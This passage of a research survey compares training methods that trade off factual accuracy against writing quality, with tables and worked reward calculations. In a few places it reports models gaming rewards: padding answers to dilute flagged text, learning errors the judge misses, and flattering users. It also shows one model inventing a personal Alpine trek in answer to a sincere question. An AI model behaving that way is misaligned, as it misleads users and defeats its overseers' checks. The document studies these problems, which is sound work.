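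The accuracy pairs seem to have affected mainly the prompts they were meant for. Adding them to standard DPO shortened answers by 4% to 8% on the three factual test sets but left the average length on AlpacaEval unchanged. The trained model also adjusted its level of detail to how much it had learned about the subject. The standard model had produced a long biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, with many errors, while the trained model wrote a short one. For the better-known Ji Sung, the trained model wrote a detailed, mostly correct biography.

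These results don't show how the stories changed, because AlpacaEval gives a single win rate for advice, explanations and creative requests together, and the researchers didn't measure output diversity.

### What the sorting contributes

Lin and colleagues tested whether the labels mattered by repeating each stage without them. In the unsorted SFT run, the model trained on equal proportions of human answers and its own answers for every prompt. In the unsorted DPO run, every prompt could produce an accuracy pair. All the DPO runs started from ordinary SFT.

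| Training | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | Correct / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, unsorted | 47.6% | 48.4 | 20.5 / 21.4 |
| SFT, sorted by prompt | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 / 19.5 |
| DPO, unsorted | 46.8% | 46.8 | 21.7 / 25.3 |
| DPO, sorted by prompt | 51.7% | 45.0 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| DPO, sorted by prompt and sentence | 51.3% | 42.9 | 25.5 / 36.8 |

*The SFT win rates are against ordinary SFT, and the DPO win rates are against ordinary SFT with standard DPO.*

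Without sorting, SFT produced a less helpful and less accurate model, though the accuracy difference was only about one point. Half of the training on factual prompts still used human answers, which may have contained facts unfamiliar to the model, and half of the training on stories used the pretrained model's own attempts.

Unsorted DPO gained 1.8 points of accuracy and lost 4.9 points of helpfulness. One would expect this if the factuality reward were also applied to stories. Wikipedia doesn't support the claim that a pig named Rosa built a rocket, so the story with the least invention would get the highest reward. In the DPO stage, sorting therefore mainly protects helpfulness, but it lowers accuracy somewhat.

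The last row shows the results of a finer sorting, by sentence. Even a factual answer contains sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course." The researchers had the model label each sentence and excluded the ones it considered non-factual from the reward. This removed nearly all the benefit of the accuracy pairs: the biography score was 42.9, compared with 42.3 for standard DPO.

They blame errors by the sentence classifier. Such errors could do so much harm because they can reverse which of two answers scores higher. Suppose answer A has 8 true claims and 4 false ones (67% true), and answer B has 9 true and 3 false (75% true). B should be preferred, but if the classifier skips a sentence containing three of A's false claims, A's score rises to 8 / 9 = 89% and DPO trains the model towards the worse answer. By contrast, when the prompt classifier misses a factual prompt, training only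 loses one accuracy pair.

### Prompts that need both facts and invention

A yes-or-no label for the whole answer works badly when a request mixes fact and fiction, such as a history of coffee told by a pig on the moon. If the label is "no", the prompt produces no accuracy pair, so nothing in training checks the historical dates. If the label is "yes", the reward also counts the invented claims about the pig.

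Suppose one answer makes eight correct claims about coffee and eight about the pig's life on the moon. Its score is 8 / 16 = 50%. Another makes six correct claims and two false ones about coffee, and only one claim about the pig. It scores 6 / 9 = 67%, so it wins despite its mistakes about coffee. If both answers follow the instruction about equally well, the 0.5-point filter won't remove the pair.

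The SFT stage has a similar problem. If an instruction is labeled as needing facts, the pretrained model's answer replaces the volunteer's, even if the volunteer's was witty. Otherwise, the volunteer's answer stays, including any facts the model never learned.

The question about Wikipedia also misses instructions that need facts from other sources. A memoir like the one Renze audited needs facts from the author's own records, and a summary needs facts from the document in the prompt. A classifier could reasonably answer "no" for both.

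Labelling individual claims would suit mixed prompts better, since one sentence can contain both a real date and an imaginary pig. FLAME's poor result with sentences doesn't rule this out, because its classifier was a fine-tuned Llama-2 70B from 2023 and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Even a few mistakes could matter, though, as the calculation with answers A and B shows.

### Adding a separate set of factual prompts

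*FACTALIGN* (2024) needs no classifier because Huang and Chen created the factual prompts separately. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate questions about specific people, places, events and other things in 38 topics. They then combined these questions with an existing collection of general preference data and applied the factuality score only to answers to the new questions.

Instead of comparing pairs, their training labels each answer as good or bad. An answer to a factual question is good if it is both accurate and detailed enough, as measured by a score that combines precision *P*, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall *R*:

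F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(1, number of claims / 100)

An answer with ten claims, all correct, has P = 1 and R = 0.1, so its score is only 0.18. This scoring stops the model from earning a high score with one or two safe facts. Each sentence is also labeled, and the label is "good" only if the evidence supports every claim in the sentence.

In runs with one round of training, removing the sentence labels lowered the F1 score from 77.1 to 73.1 out of 100. FLAME's classifier had to identify which sentences needed checking, whereas Huang and Chen checked the claims in every sentence and used the results as the training signal.

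Over three rounds, the full method raised the F1 score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 61.7 to 86.5. Its score on a general chat benchmark rose from 4.41 to 5.70 out of 10. Most of the F1 gain came from longer answers. The average answer grew from about 67 claims to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. By my arithmetic from those averages, unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to 28. For Llama 3 8B, they fell from about 34 to 29 even though the answers became longer.

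The experiment also shows that training only on the factual part doesn't work. Without the general data, Gemma overfitted and often repeated itself, and its F1 score ended at 61.3, slightly below where it started.

### One factuality label for every prompt

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, don't sort prompts at all. Their method, F-DPO, applies one kind of factuality label to every preference pair. A judging model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss:

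L = −log σ( β · [m − λ · Δh] )

Here *m*, the expression in square brackets in the ordinary DPO loss, measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. Δh is 1 when only the preferred answer is factual and 0 when both answers have the same label. The researchers recommend λ = 100.

The extra term keeps training focused on factual differences. The size of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(β · [m − λ · Δh]). With β = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, and m = 40, this factor is about 0.02 in ordinary DPO, so the pair has almost no further effect. The extra term raises the factor above 0.99 when λ = 100 and Δh = 1.

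The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For four of them, the table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased the error rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven and better than the original model in all but Gemma 2 2B. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged these answers, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the training data. On AlpacaEval, the improvements over the original models were small or absent, and Qwen3 8B's error rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

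Stories would be a problem for F-DPO's labels. The instructions to the judge count invented names, fabricated details and unverifiable statements as hallucinations, so a story about a pig called Rosa would be labelled as hallucinated. If both answers are stories, they get the same label and the training is ordinary DPO. If one is a story and the other is a few dry facts about pigs and the moon, F-DPO treats the facts as the preferred answer, whichever one people chose. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend F-DPO for factual and safety-critical tasks, not creative writing, and warn that a very large λ may suppress creativity.

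The factuality scores also reflect other qualities. One user wanted a playful, adventure-style guide to keeping a divorce away from lawyers and the authorities. The standard model wrote one, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that it encouraged illegal behaviour. The F-DPO model kept some of the treasure-hunt language but gave lawful advice, and its answers in these examples scored 8 to 9. The lawful answer may be better, but much of the difference in scores reflects safety rather than accuracy.

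### Pass or fail for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, sort prompts but train only on the factual ones. They start with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and use GPT-4.1 to pick out the examples whose answers contain checkable facts. The model has already completed its general training, so the question is whether it keeps its other skills after training on these examples.

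For each prompt, the model samples several answers, and a larger model compares each one with web pages found in advance. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it, depends on the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from their rewards.

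A pass-or-fail reward is harder to exploit than the percentage FLAME uses. An answer with six true claims and four false ones scores 60%, and adding ten safe, trivial facts raises that to 80%. The pass-or-fail reward is 0 either way. The disadvantage is that an otherwise excellent answer with one small error gets the same reward as nonsense.

With Qwen3 8B, this training reduced the hallucination rate in long answers by 39.3%. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", it gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Chen and colleagues report no loss in instruction-following, mathematics or code. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when it was trained with a percentage reward.

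This is good evidence that factual training needn't damage other skills, but the researchers stopped training if any of their ten skill benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so the method ruled out a large loss. Also, none of those benchmarks specifically measures creative writing or output diversity.

The reward might suit mixed prompts better than FLAME's, because it penalises only contradictions. If a prompt asks for a history of coffee narrated by a pig on the moon, the answer could pass as long as its facts about coffee were right, because no web page contradicts the fictional parts. But a false claim about an obscure subject can also pass if none of the retrieved pages mentions it.

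### A separate reward for each prompt

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, go furthest in treating prompts differently, giving each one its own rubric, a weighted list of requirements. A small model first gives the prompt a rough task label, and GPT-5 then uses the label and the prompt to write the rubric. A wrong label should do less harm than in FLAME, because it only guides how GPT-5 writes the rubric and doesn't determine which kind of training the prompt gets.

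During reinforcement learning, a judging model marks each requirement as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The weighted average is the rubric score s_r. The judge also gives the whole answer an overall score s_g, and small programs check explicit limits, such as length or required words, to give s_c. All three scores lie between 0 and 1:

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

If a prompt has no such limits, s_c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 training steps.

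A rubric can score a pig's history of coffee without classifying the request as fact or fiction, because the pig narrator doesn't lower the score for accuracy. Suppose the rubric gives a weight of 3 to correct dates and places, 2 to keeping the pig as narrator, and 1 to humour. A funny answer that keeps the pig but gets half credit for accuracy because some dates are wrong scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.75. An accurate but dry history without the pig scores 3 / 6 = 0.5, and an answer that meets every requirement scores 1.

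But the rubric doesn't supply the correct dates. The programs can't check facts, and the method has no retrieval step, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Weng and colleagues tested their scores on RewardBench 2, which measures whether a scoring system picks the best of several answers. With the stronger judge, the overall score alone reached 76.8 on the factuality questions, the rubric alone 69.4, and the two together 79.7. With a weaker judge, the rubric did slightly better than the overall score. The stronger judge's results raise doubts about the training schedule, which gradually removes the overall score even though it was more accurate than the rubric on facts.

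Both trained models improved at following instructions and at creative writing. On general reasoning, GLM-4.7-Flash improved and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed about the same. But the main tests don't measure hallucination in the trained models' answers, so these gains could have come with more invented facts. One remedy would be to check the rubric's factual requirements against retrieved pages, as Chen and colleagues do for whole answers, and let the judge score the other requirements.

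## Reinforcement learning for writing quality and accuracy together

*HARPO*, a 2026 paper by Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei, is probably the most direct published test of the conflict between writing quality and accuracy. Unlike Weng and colleagues' main tests, it measures both writing quality and hallucination. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward for good writing, a reward for staying faithful to a source, or both.

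The HARPO method has three parts: a reward model that scores faithfulness and writing quality, a rule for combining the two scores, and a schedule that moves from creative prompts to prompts with a source.

### Comparing answers within a group

HARPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as Chen and colleagues' pass-or-fail training does, and calculates each answer's advantage in the same way, from the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected score, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate it. To keep each update small, HARPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen 28% above its value at sampling.

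The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within a group, so adding 1 to every reward or multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change them. A group of two answers with rewards of −0.01 and −0.04 therefore gets advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a group with rewards of 10 and 0.

### Averaging the rewards or gating one of them

FLAME could keep its factuality pairs separate from its other preference pairs, but standard GRPO needs a single reward score for each answer. The developer therefore has to decide how heavily to weigh good writing against unsupported claims.

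HARPO's reward model reads the source and the answer and flags any span of text that the source doesn't support. The faithfulness reward is

R_faith = 1 if it flags nothing, and −(flagged characters / all characters) otherwise

The writing reward, R_write, comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer for helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty. The simplest way to combine the two is to scale R_write to lie between 0 and 1 and take the average:

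R_average = (R_faith + R_write) / 2

HARPO uses a gate instead, so the writing reward counts only if the reward model has flagged nothing:

R_gate = R_faith + R_write if nothing is flagged, and R_faith otherwise

Suppose the model writes two summaries of an article about coffee prices, and both contain an unsupported claim.

| Summary | Text flagged | Writing reward | Averaged reward | Gated reward |
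|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | 4% | 1.0 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| Plain | 1% | 0.2 | 0.095 | −0.01 |

Averaging favours the vivid summary, although it has four times as much unsupported text. The gate reverses the order.

If one of the answers is clean, both rules rank it first, because a clean answer averages at least 0.5 and a flagged one always averages less. The rules can still differ in which flagged answers they encourage. Here the group has four summaries: a clean but plain one, the vivid one, and two copies of the plain one with 1% flagged.

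| Summary | Averaged reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, writing 0.2 | 0.60 | +1.25 | 1.20 | +1.73 |
| 4% flagged, writing 1.0 | 0.48 | +0.72 | −0.04 | −0.62 |
| 1% flagged, writing 0.2 (two copies) | 0.095 | −0.98 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

With averaging, training makes the vivid summary more likely, unsupported claims included. With the gate, it makes that summary less likely.

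Because of the gate, the model learns nothing about style from a difficult prompt if every sampled answer contains an error. Padding an answer can also raise the faithfulness reward, because the reward depends on the share of text that is flagged. A false claim of 40 characters makes up 4% of a 1,000-character summary but only 1% of a 4,000-character one.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for gating. It found that when one goal is much easier than another, the model often pursues the easier one even if the harder one has a larger weight. Counting the reward for the easier goal only after the reward for the harder one passes a threshold worked better than raising the harder goal's weight. The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and code, so the result may not carry over to writing, where it isn't obvious which goal is easier.

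Liu and colleagues also show that adding rewards before calculating advantages loses information. Suppose accuracy and liveliness each earn 0 or 1. Two answers with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each reward and add those, which makes the gap in advantages twice as large for totals of 0 and 2 as for 0 and 1. Their method still doesn't favor an accurate, dull answer over a lively, inaccurate one, or the reverse. Each answer scores higher on one reward, so with equal weights its two advantages cancel out. The developer has to choose which reward takes priority, and HARPO's gate prioritizes faithfulness.

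### A schedule from stories to summaries

The training prompts included 3,000 creative-writing requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Another 2,217 asked for summaries and 1,452 asked questions about a supplied text. At step *t* of *T*, the share of creative prompts is

r(t) = 0.9 · cos(πt / 2T) + 0.05

The share of creative writing in training starts at 95%, drops to 69% halfway through and 50% after two thirds of the steps, and ends at 5%. The researchers start with mostly creative writing because they expect it to build on the model's existing language skills, which should keep early training stable. The final 5% is meant to prevent forgetting.

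### What each reward did to the model

The researchers tested summaries of 831 documents, answers to 2,556 questions that require combining several sources (MultiHopRAG), and responses to 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult general prompts from the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. For the Arena-Hard prompts, a judging model compares each response with one from a fixed model. Lower is better in the first two columns of results.

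| Qwen3-4B | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers, MultiHopRAG | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Averaged rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The single-reward runs show a large conflict. Training for faithfulness cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 61 to 6 but nearly halved the writing score. Training for writing more than doubled the writing score but raised the number of hallucinated summaries to 202. Each run also used only prompts for its own task, so these results don't show how much of the change came from the reward and how much from leaving out the other task.

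Under the writing reward, the hallucination rate fell slightly on MultiHopRAG, but summaries were less accurate. Some of this harm may be due to length, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. Summaries kept getting longer throughout training under the writing reward, while the faithfulness reward quickly made them short. If every claim has the same independent chance of being unsupported, 3.7 times as many claims would be enough to raise the rate from 7.3% to 24.3%. The researchers don't compare summaries of equal length, so we can't tell how much less reliable the individual claims became.

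Shorter answers aren't always better, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that optimising for factuality alone can have unintended results. One response, in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), is to reward answers for covering the information a question calls for, using a separate rubric for each question.

HARPO kept most of the gain in faithfulness, with 9 hallucinated summaries, and about 40% of the gain in writing. It produced 22 fewer hallucinated summaries than averaging, which is more than sampling variation would explain, and scored more than twice as high on general prompts. The two methods' writing scores on 250 prompts are too close to tell apart, as are their MultiHopRAG rates.

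HARPO also improved four other Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on every measure. For Qwen3-8B, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56%, and the writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. Some of the other gains were tiny. Qwen2.5-3B's writing score rose from 2.33 to 2.66, a gain of less than one prompt in 250. Only Qwen3-4B has results for the other reward rules, so gating and averaging can be compared on that model alone.

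### Whether the gate or the schedule did the work

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed mix of prompts and with the schedule reversed.

| Order of prompts | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers, MultiHopRAG | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative first, then source-based (HARPO) | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 |
| Fixed random mix | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65 |
| Source-based first, then creative | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30 |

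After training with the reversed schedule, the model produced 80 hallucinated summaries, up from 61 before training. The gate was presumably active throughout, since this was a test of the schedule, so the gate alone can't guarantee faithfulness. The kind of prompt that came last seems to have had the most influence, much as in Ding and colleagues' staged training.

The fixed-mix run raises a bigger doubt about whether the gate helps. It produced 4.09% hallucinated summaries and a writing score of 23.65, while averaging produced 3.73% and 28.83. If the averaged run also used a fixed mix, the gate brought no benefit and the schedule produced all of the improvement. If the averaged run used HARPO's schedule, the gate cut the hallucination rate from 3.73% to 1.08%. According to the paper, the averaged run used the same training data and a different reward strategy, but this doesn't establish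 which schedule it used.

We still need an experiment that tests each reward rule with both orders of prompts and repeats each combination several times. The researchers ran every experiment only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

### How much the scores can prove

The hallucination rates in these tables come from the same model that supplied the reward. It is a Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported spans. On RAGTruth's test set, 81% of the summaries it flagged contained a hallucination, but it caught only 61% of the summaries that had one.

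An unsupported claim that the reward model misses can still earn the full writing reward. Training may therefore teach the model to make the kinds of error that its judge misses, and the same judge would miss them again in the test. *HARPO* acknowledges this problem. This judge found errors in 1.08% of the summaries, but the true rate could be much higher. The paper labels the column "HHEM", which is also the name of a separate hallucination detector from Vectara, the company that compiled the documents. Running that detector on the same summaries would be an easy independent check.

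The writing scores may be inflated for all three kinds of run that used the writing reward. The reward model learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, which also supplied the writing test, and the paper describes no separate set of prompts held back for testing. The Qwen models were trained on other prompts, but their reward may still have favored what wins on the test prompts. This is less of a problem when comparing HARPO with averaging, because both used the same reward model.

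The experiment also measures faithfulness to the source rather than factuality. HARPO would reward a summary that repeated a misprinted date from its source and could penalise one that corrected it. To test factuality, a developer could check answers against web pages, as Chen and colleagues do, and count the writing reward only for answers that pass.

#### Stories without a source

The paper doesn't explain how the reward model scores a story for faithfulness when the prompt has no source. If it flags nothing, every story gets 1 point for faithfulness, which cancels out within the group, so only the writing reward matters. If it flags everything invented as unsupported, one invented character is enough to close the gate, and the story with the least flagged text gets the highest reward. The large gains in creative writing suggest that the gate was usually open for stories.

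In that case the gate mainly affects prompts with a source, where it stops the model from embellishing a summary. That is useful, but it doesn't train the model to recognize when invention is welcome. Suppose a user pastes in a history of coffee and asks for it to be retold by a pig on the moon. A strict reward model would flag the pig as unsupported by the source, even though the user asked for it, and the answer would get no reward for its writing.

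### The seesaw between constraints and creativity

Other studies combine a writing reward with the goal of following explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, call the conflict between the two a "seesaw effect". They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and called the result Rubicon.

One run used only creativity and empathy rubrics, and the model's scores on Collie and IFEval, two tests of constraint-following, fell by 6.0 and 5.9 points. Another run used only instruction-following rubrics, and the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, fell by 2.2 points. The paper reports that training on both kinds at once often reduced overall performance, but it gives no figures for such a run.

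One approach is to train the model in two stages. The model first learns to follow constraints, with programs checking many of its answers, and then trains on creative and social tasks.

| Test | Before training | Rubicon |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.35 | 79.55 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 |

Training in two stages avoided most of the loss caused by creative training alone. IFEval scores fell by less than 2 points, and Collie scores rose. But without results for a joint run, we can't tell whether two stages work better than training on a good mix all at once. Huang and colleagues call their schedule a pragmatic measure and don't claim it is definitive.

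Rubicon trains on creative tasks last, the order that made hallucinations worse in the HARPO experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can learn to stay within 200 words and still invent a birthplace, an error that neither IFEval nor Collie would detect.

In one example, Huang and colleagues asked both models, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it doesn't have personal moments as humans do and offered to help the user think about the question. Rubicon described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with aching legs and numb fingers.

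The rubric printed alongside this example has criteria for a calm, authentic voice and specific sensory details, but none for truth. The prompt wasn't a request for a story, so a reader could take the answer as a sincere claim, and Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere claims. This is a single example, chosen to display a style, but it shows how a writing reward can turn a truthful answer into an invented one without breaking any constraint.

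Huang and colleagues' framework also allows a veto, which works like HARPO's gate. An answer that fails a critical requirement loses its rewards for everything else. To stop the model from earning high scores through flattery, they used a veto to give zero to any answer that began by praising the user's question or that contained self-praise. The same mechanism could enforce accuracy if there were a reliable way to check it.

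### Keeping rule-breakers below average

In *RLMR* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues study constraint-following in creative writing. In one example, the model must write an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that begins with the letter X. The writing reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows both rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them.

Subtracting a fixed penalty may not be enough to discourage answers that break a rule. Suppose three answers score 8, 8 and 3 for writing, and the second breaks a rule. After a penalty of 1, the scores are 8, 7 and 3, and the average is 6. The second answer is still above average, so GRPO makes it more likely.

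RLMR therefore calculates the penalty δ separately for each group. In a group of *n* answers, let *k* be the number that break a rule, r_max the highest score among those *k*, and Σr the sum of all the original scores. The best rule-breaker must end up at least γ below the new average:

r_max − δ ≤ (Σr − kδ) / n − γ

Solving for the penalty gives

δ ≥ (n · r_max + n · γ − Σr) / (n − k)

With γ = 1, the example needs a penalty of (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so training now discourages the second answer.

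This is milder than HARPO's gate, which would rank the rule-breaking answer last. Here, that answer still ranks above the dull one that followed the rules. When every answer fails, RLMR discards the group, while HARPO favours the answer with the smallest share of flagged text.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on four models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reward | Writing quality (WritingBench) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
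|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Averaged | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

ComplexBench and IFEval both measure how well a model follows instructions. The runs trained on a single reward again move the scores in opposite directions, and RLMR beats averaging the rewards on all three tests. But the full method also leaves out groups of answers that add little to training, such as those in which every answer scores very high or very low. Without this filtering, its lead in writing quality over averaging shrinks from 0.80 to 0.21. The adjusted penalty may therefore explain only about a quarter of that gain, though it explains most of the gain in following instructions.

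People also compared answers to 200 prompts. They preferred RLMR's answer to the writing-only model's in 45.5% of cases and to the averaged model's in 33.5%. The remaining cases were ties and losses. None of these tests measures factual accuracy. A biography with the requested length and format would pass the constraint check even if its dates were all wrong.

### Training on one criterion at a time

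A developer can also avoid combining rewards by training a specialist model for each reward and distilling the specialists into one model. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead train a single model throughout. They sort rubric items for health questions into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction-following, awareness of context, and quality of communication. They base the reward on one class at a time, switching classes between epochs.

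They argue that a weighted average hides differences between answers. If every class has the same variance σ², no two classes have a correlation above ρ, and β is each class's share of the total weight, then

variance of the average ≤ σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · Σβ²)

For five equally weighted classes and ρ = 0.3, the average has at most 44% of the variance of a single class. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the variance was 0.10 for the average and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the separate classes.

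Alternating the criteria between epochs would more likely help by changing how answers are ranked than by widening the range of rewards, because GRPO already widens a narrow range when it divides by the standard deviation. An accurate but incomplete answer can rank above a thorough answer with an error during the accuracy epoch, even if it would rank below it when all the criteria are averaged.

Alternating beat averaging for all four model sizes on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics. The gains were small, between 0.011 and 0.026 on a 0-to-1 scale, but they are averages over five runs.

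The order of the classes mattered here too. Lan and colleagues tried each class on a sample of the data before every epoch and continued with the one that gave the best result. With a 30% sample, this raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.712 to 0.746. The search used each of the five classes three times, so the gain came from the order alone.

Unlike the constraint studies, this one includes accuracy among its goals. But it has no creative prompts, and its main results combine all five classes into one score, which could rise even if accuracy fell. A comparable experiment for an assistant would alternate between training for factual accuracy and training for storytelling, and report a separate score for each after every epoch. That would show whether each storytelling epoch undid some of the gain in accuracy.

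### Equal weights with unequal influence

Choosing weights for a combined rubric is harder than it looks. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a criterion's influence also depends on how well the judge can tell success from failure. They call this the criterion's gain:

gain = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it isn't

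influence on the reward = weight × gain

The earlier rubric for a pig's history of coffee gave a weight of 3 to correct dates, 2 to keeping the pig as narrator and 1 to humour. Suppose the judge always scores the pig and the jokes correctly and always gives full marks for correct dates, but also gives full marks for dates to half of the answers that get them wrong. Correct dates then raise the average score by 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 points, while keeping the pig raises it by 2, even though the developer meant accuracy to matter most.

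Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious correction, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the judge's random errors on criteria where it can barely tell success from failure.

Their alternative is to limit extreme scores. For each group of answers, they find a typical low and a typical high score and move any score outside that range to its nearest end. An extreme score from the judge on one criterion can no longer outweigh several smaller differences. This raised the share of fully correct rankings to 77.2%.

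They also used the method to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts. Its WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 52.2, but reached only 45.8 when they averaged the unadjusted scores instead. These results are averages over three training runs and measure writing quality, not accuracy. The coffee rubric needs a better check of the dates. Limiting extreme scores wouldn't fix it, because the judge gives the wrong dates an ordinary passing mark.

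## How post-training narrows creative answers

Post-training can also cause the opposite error, where a model gives much the same answer each time to a prompt that allows thousands. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind. Each story is acceptable on its own, so a user who asks only once won't notice the problem.

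### How a small gap in reward removes variety

The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps determine how far reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers. If p_ref is the starting model's probability for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty, training maximises

average reward − β · Σ p(y|x) · log[ p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(x, y) − β · log[ p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ] to have the same value for every answer, and solving for *p* gives

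p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO starts from the same objective, so its ideal result has the same form.

Suppose the starting model has three plots for the pig story, and the reward model slightly prefers the rocket.

| Plot | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
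| The pig builds a rocket | 1.0 | 40% | 46% | 87% | 98.3% |
| Geese carry her | 0.8 | 35% | 33% | 10% | 1.6% |
| She climbs a beanstalk | 0.7 | 25% | 21% | 3% | 0.2% |
| *Chance that two stories share a plot* | | 35% | 36% | 77% | 97% |

At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of the rocket story multiplies its odds over the geese story by e², or about 7.4. The reward model only has to score the rocket story consistently a little higher to produce this shift. The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may not reach.

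If all three plots earned the same reward, the probabilities would stay at 40, 35 and 25%. So the penalty and the optimisation don't remove variety by themselves, but they do when the reward model scores equally good answers differently.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a systematic reason for unequal scores. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical answers even when a less typical one is just as good. The researchers use a base model's probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

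r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

p(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. With γ = 5, the probabilities of the three equally good plots would change from 40, 35 and 25% to 62, 32 and 6%.

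To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

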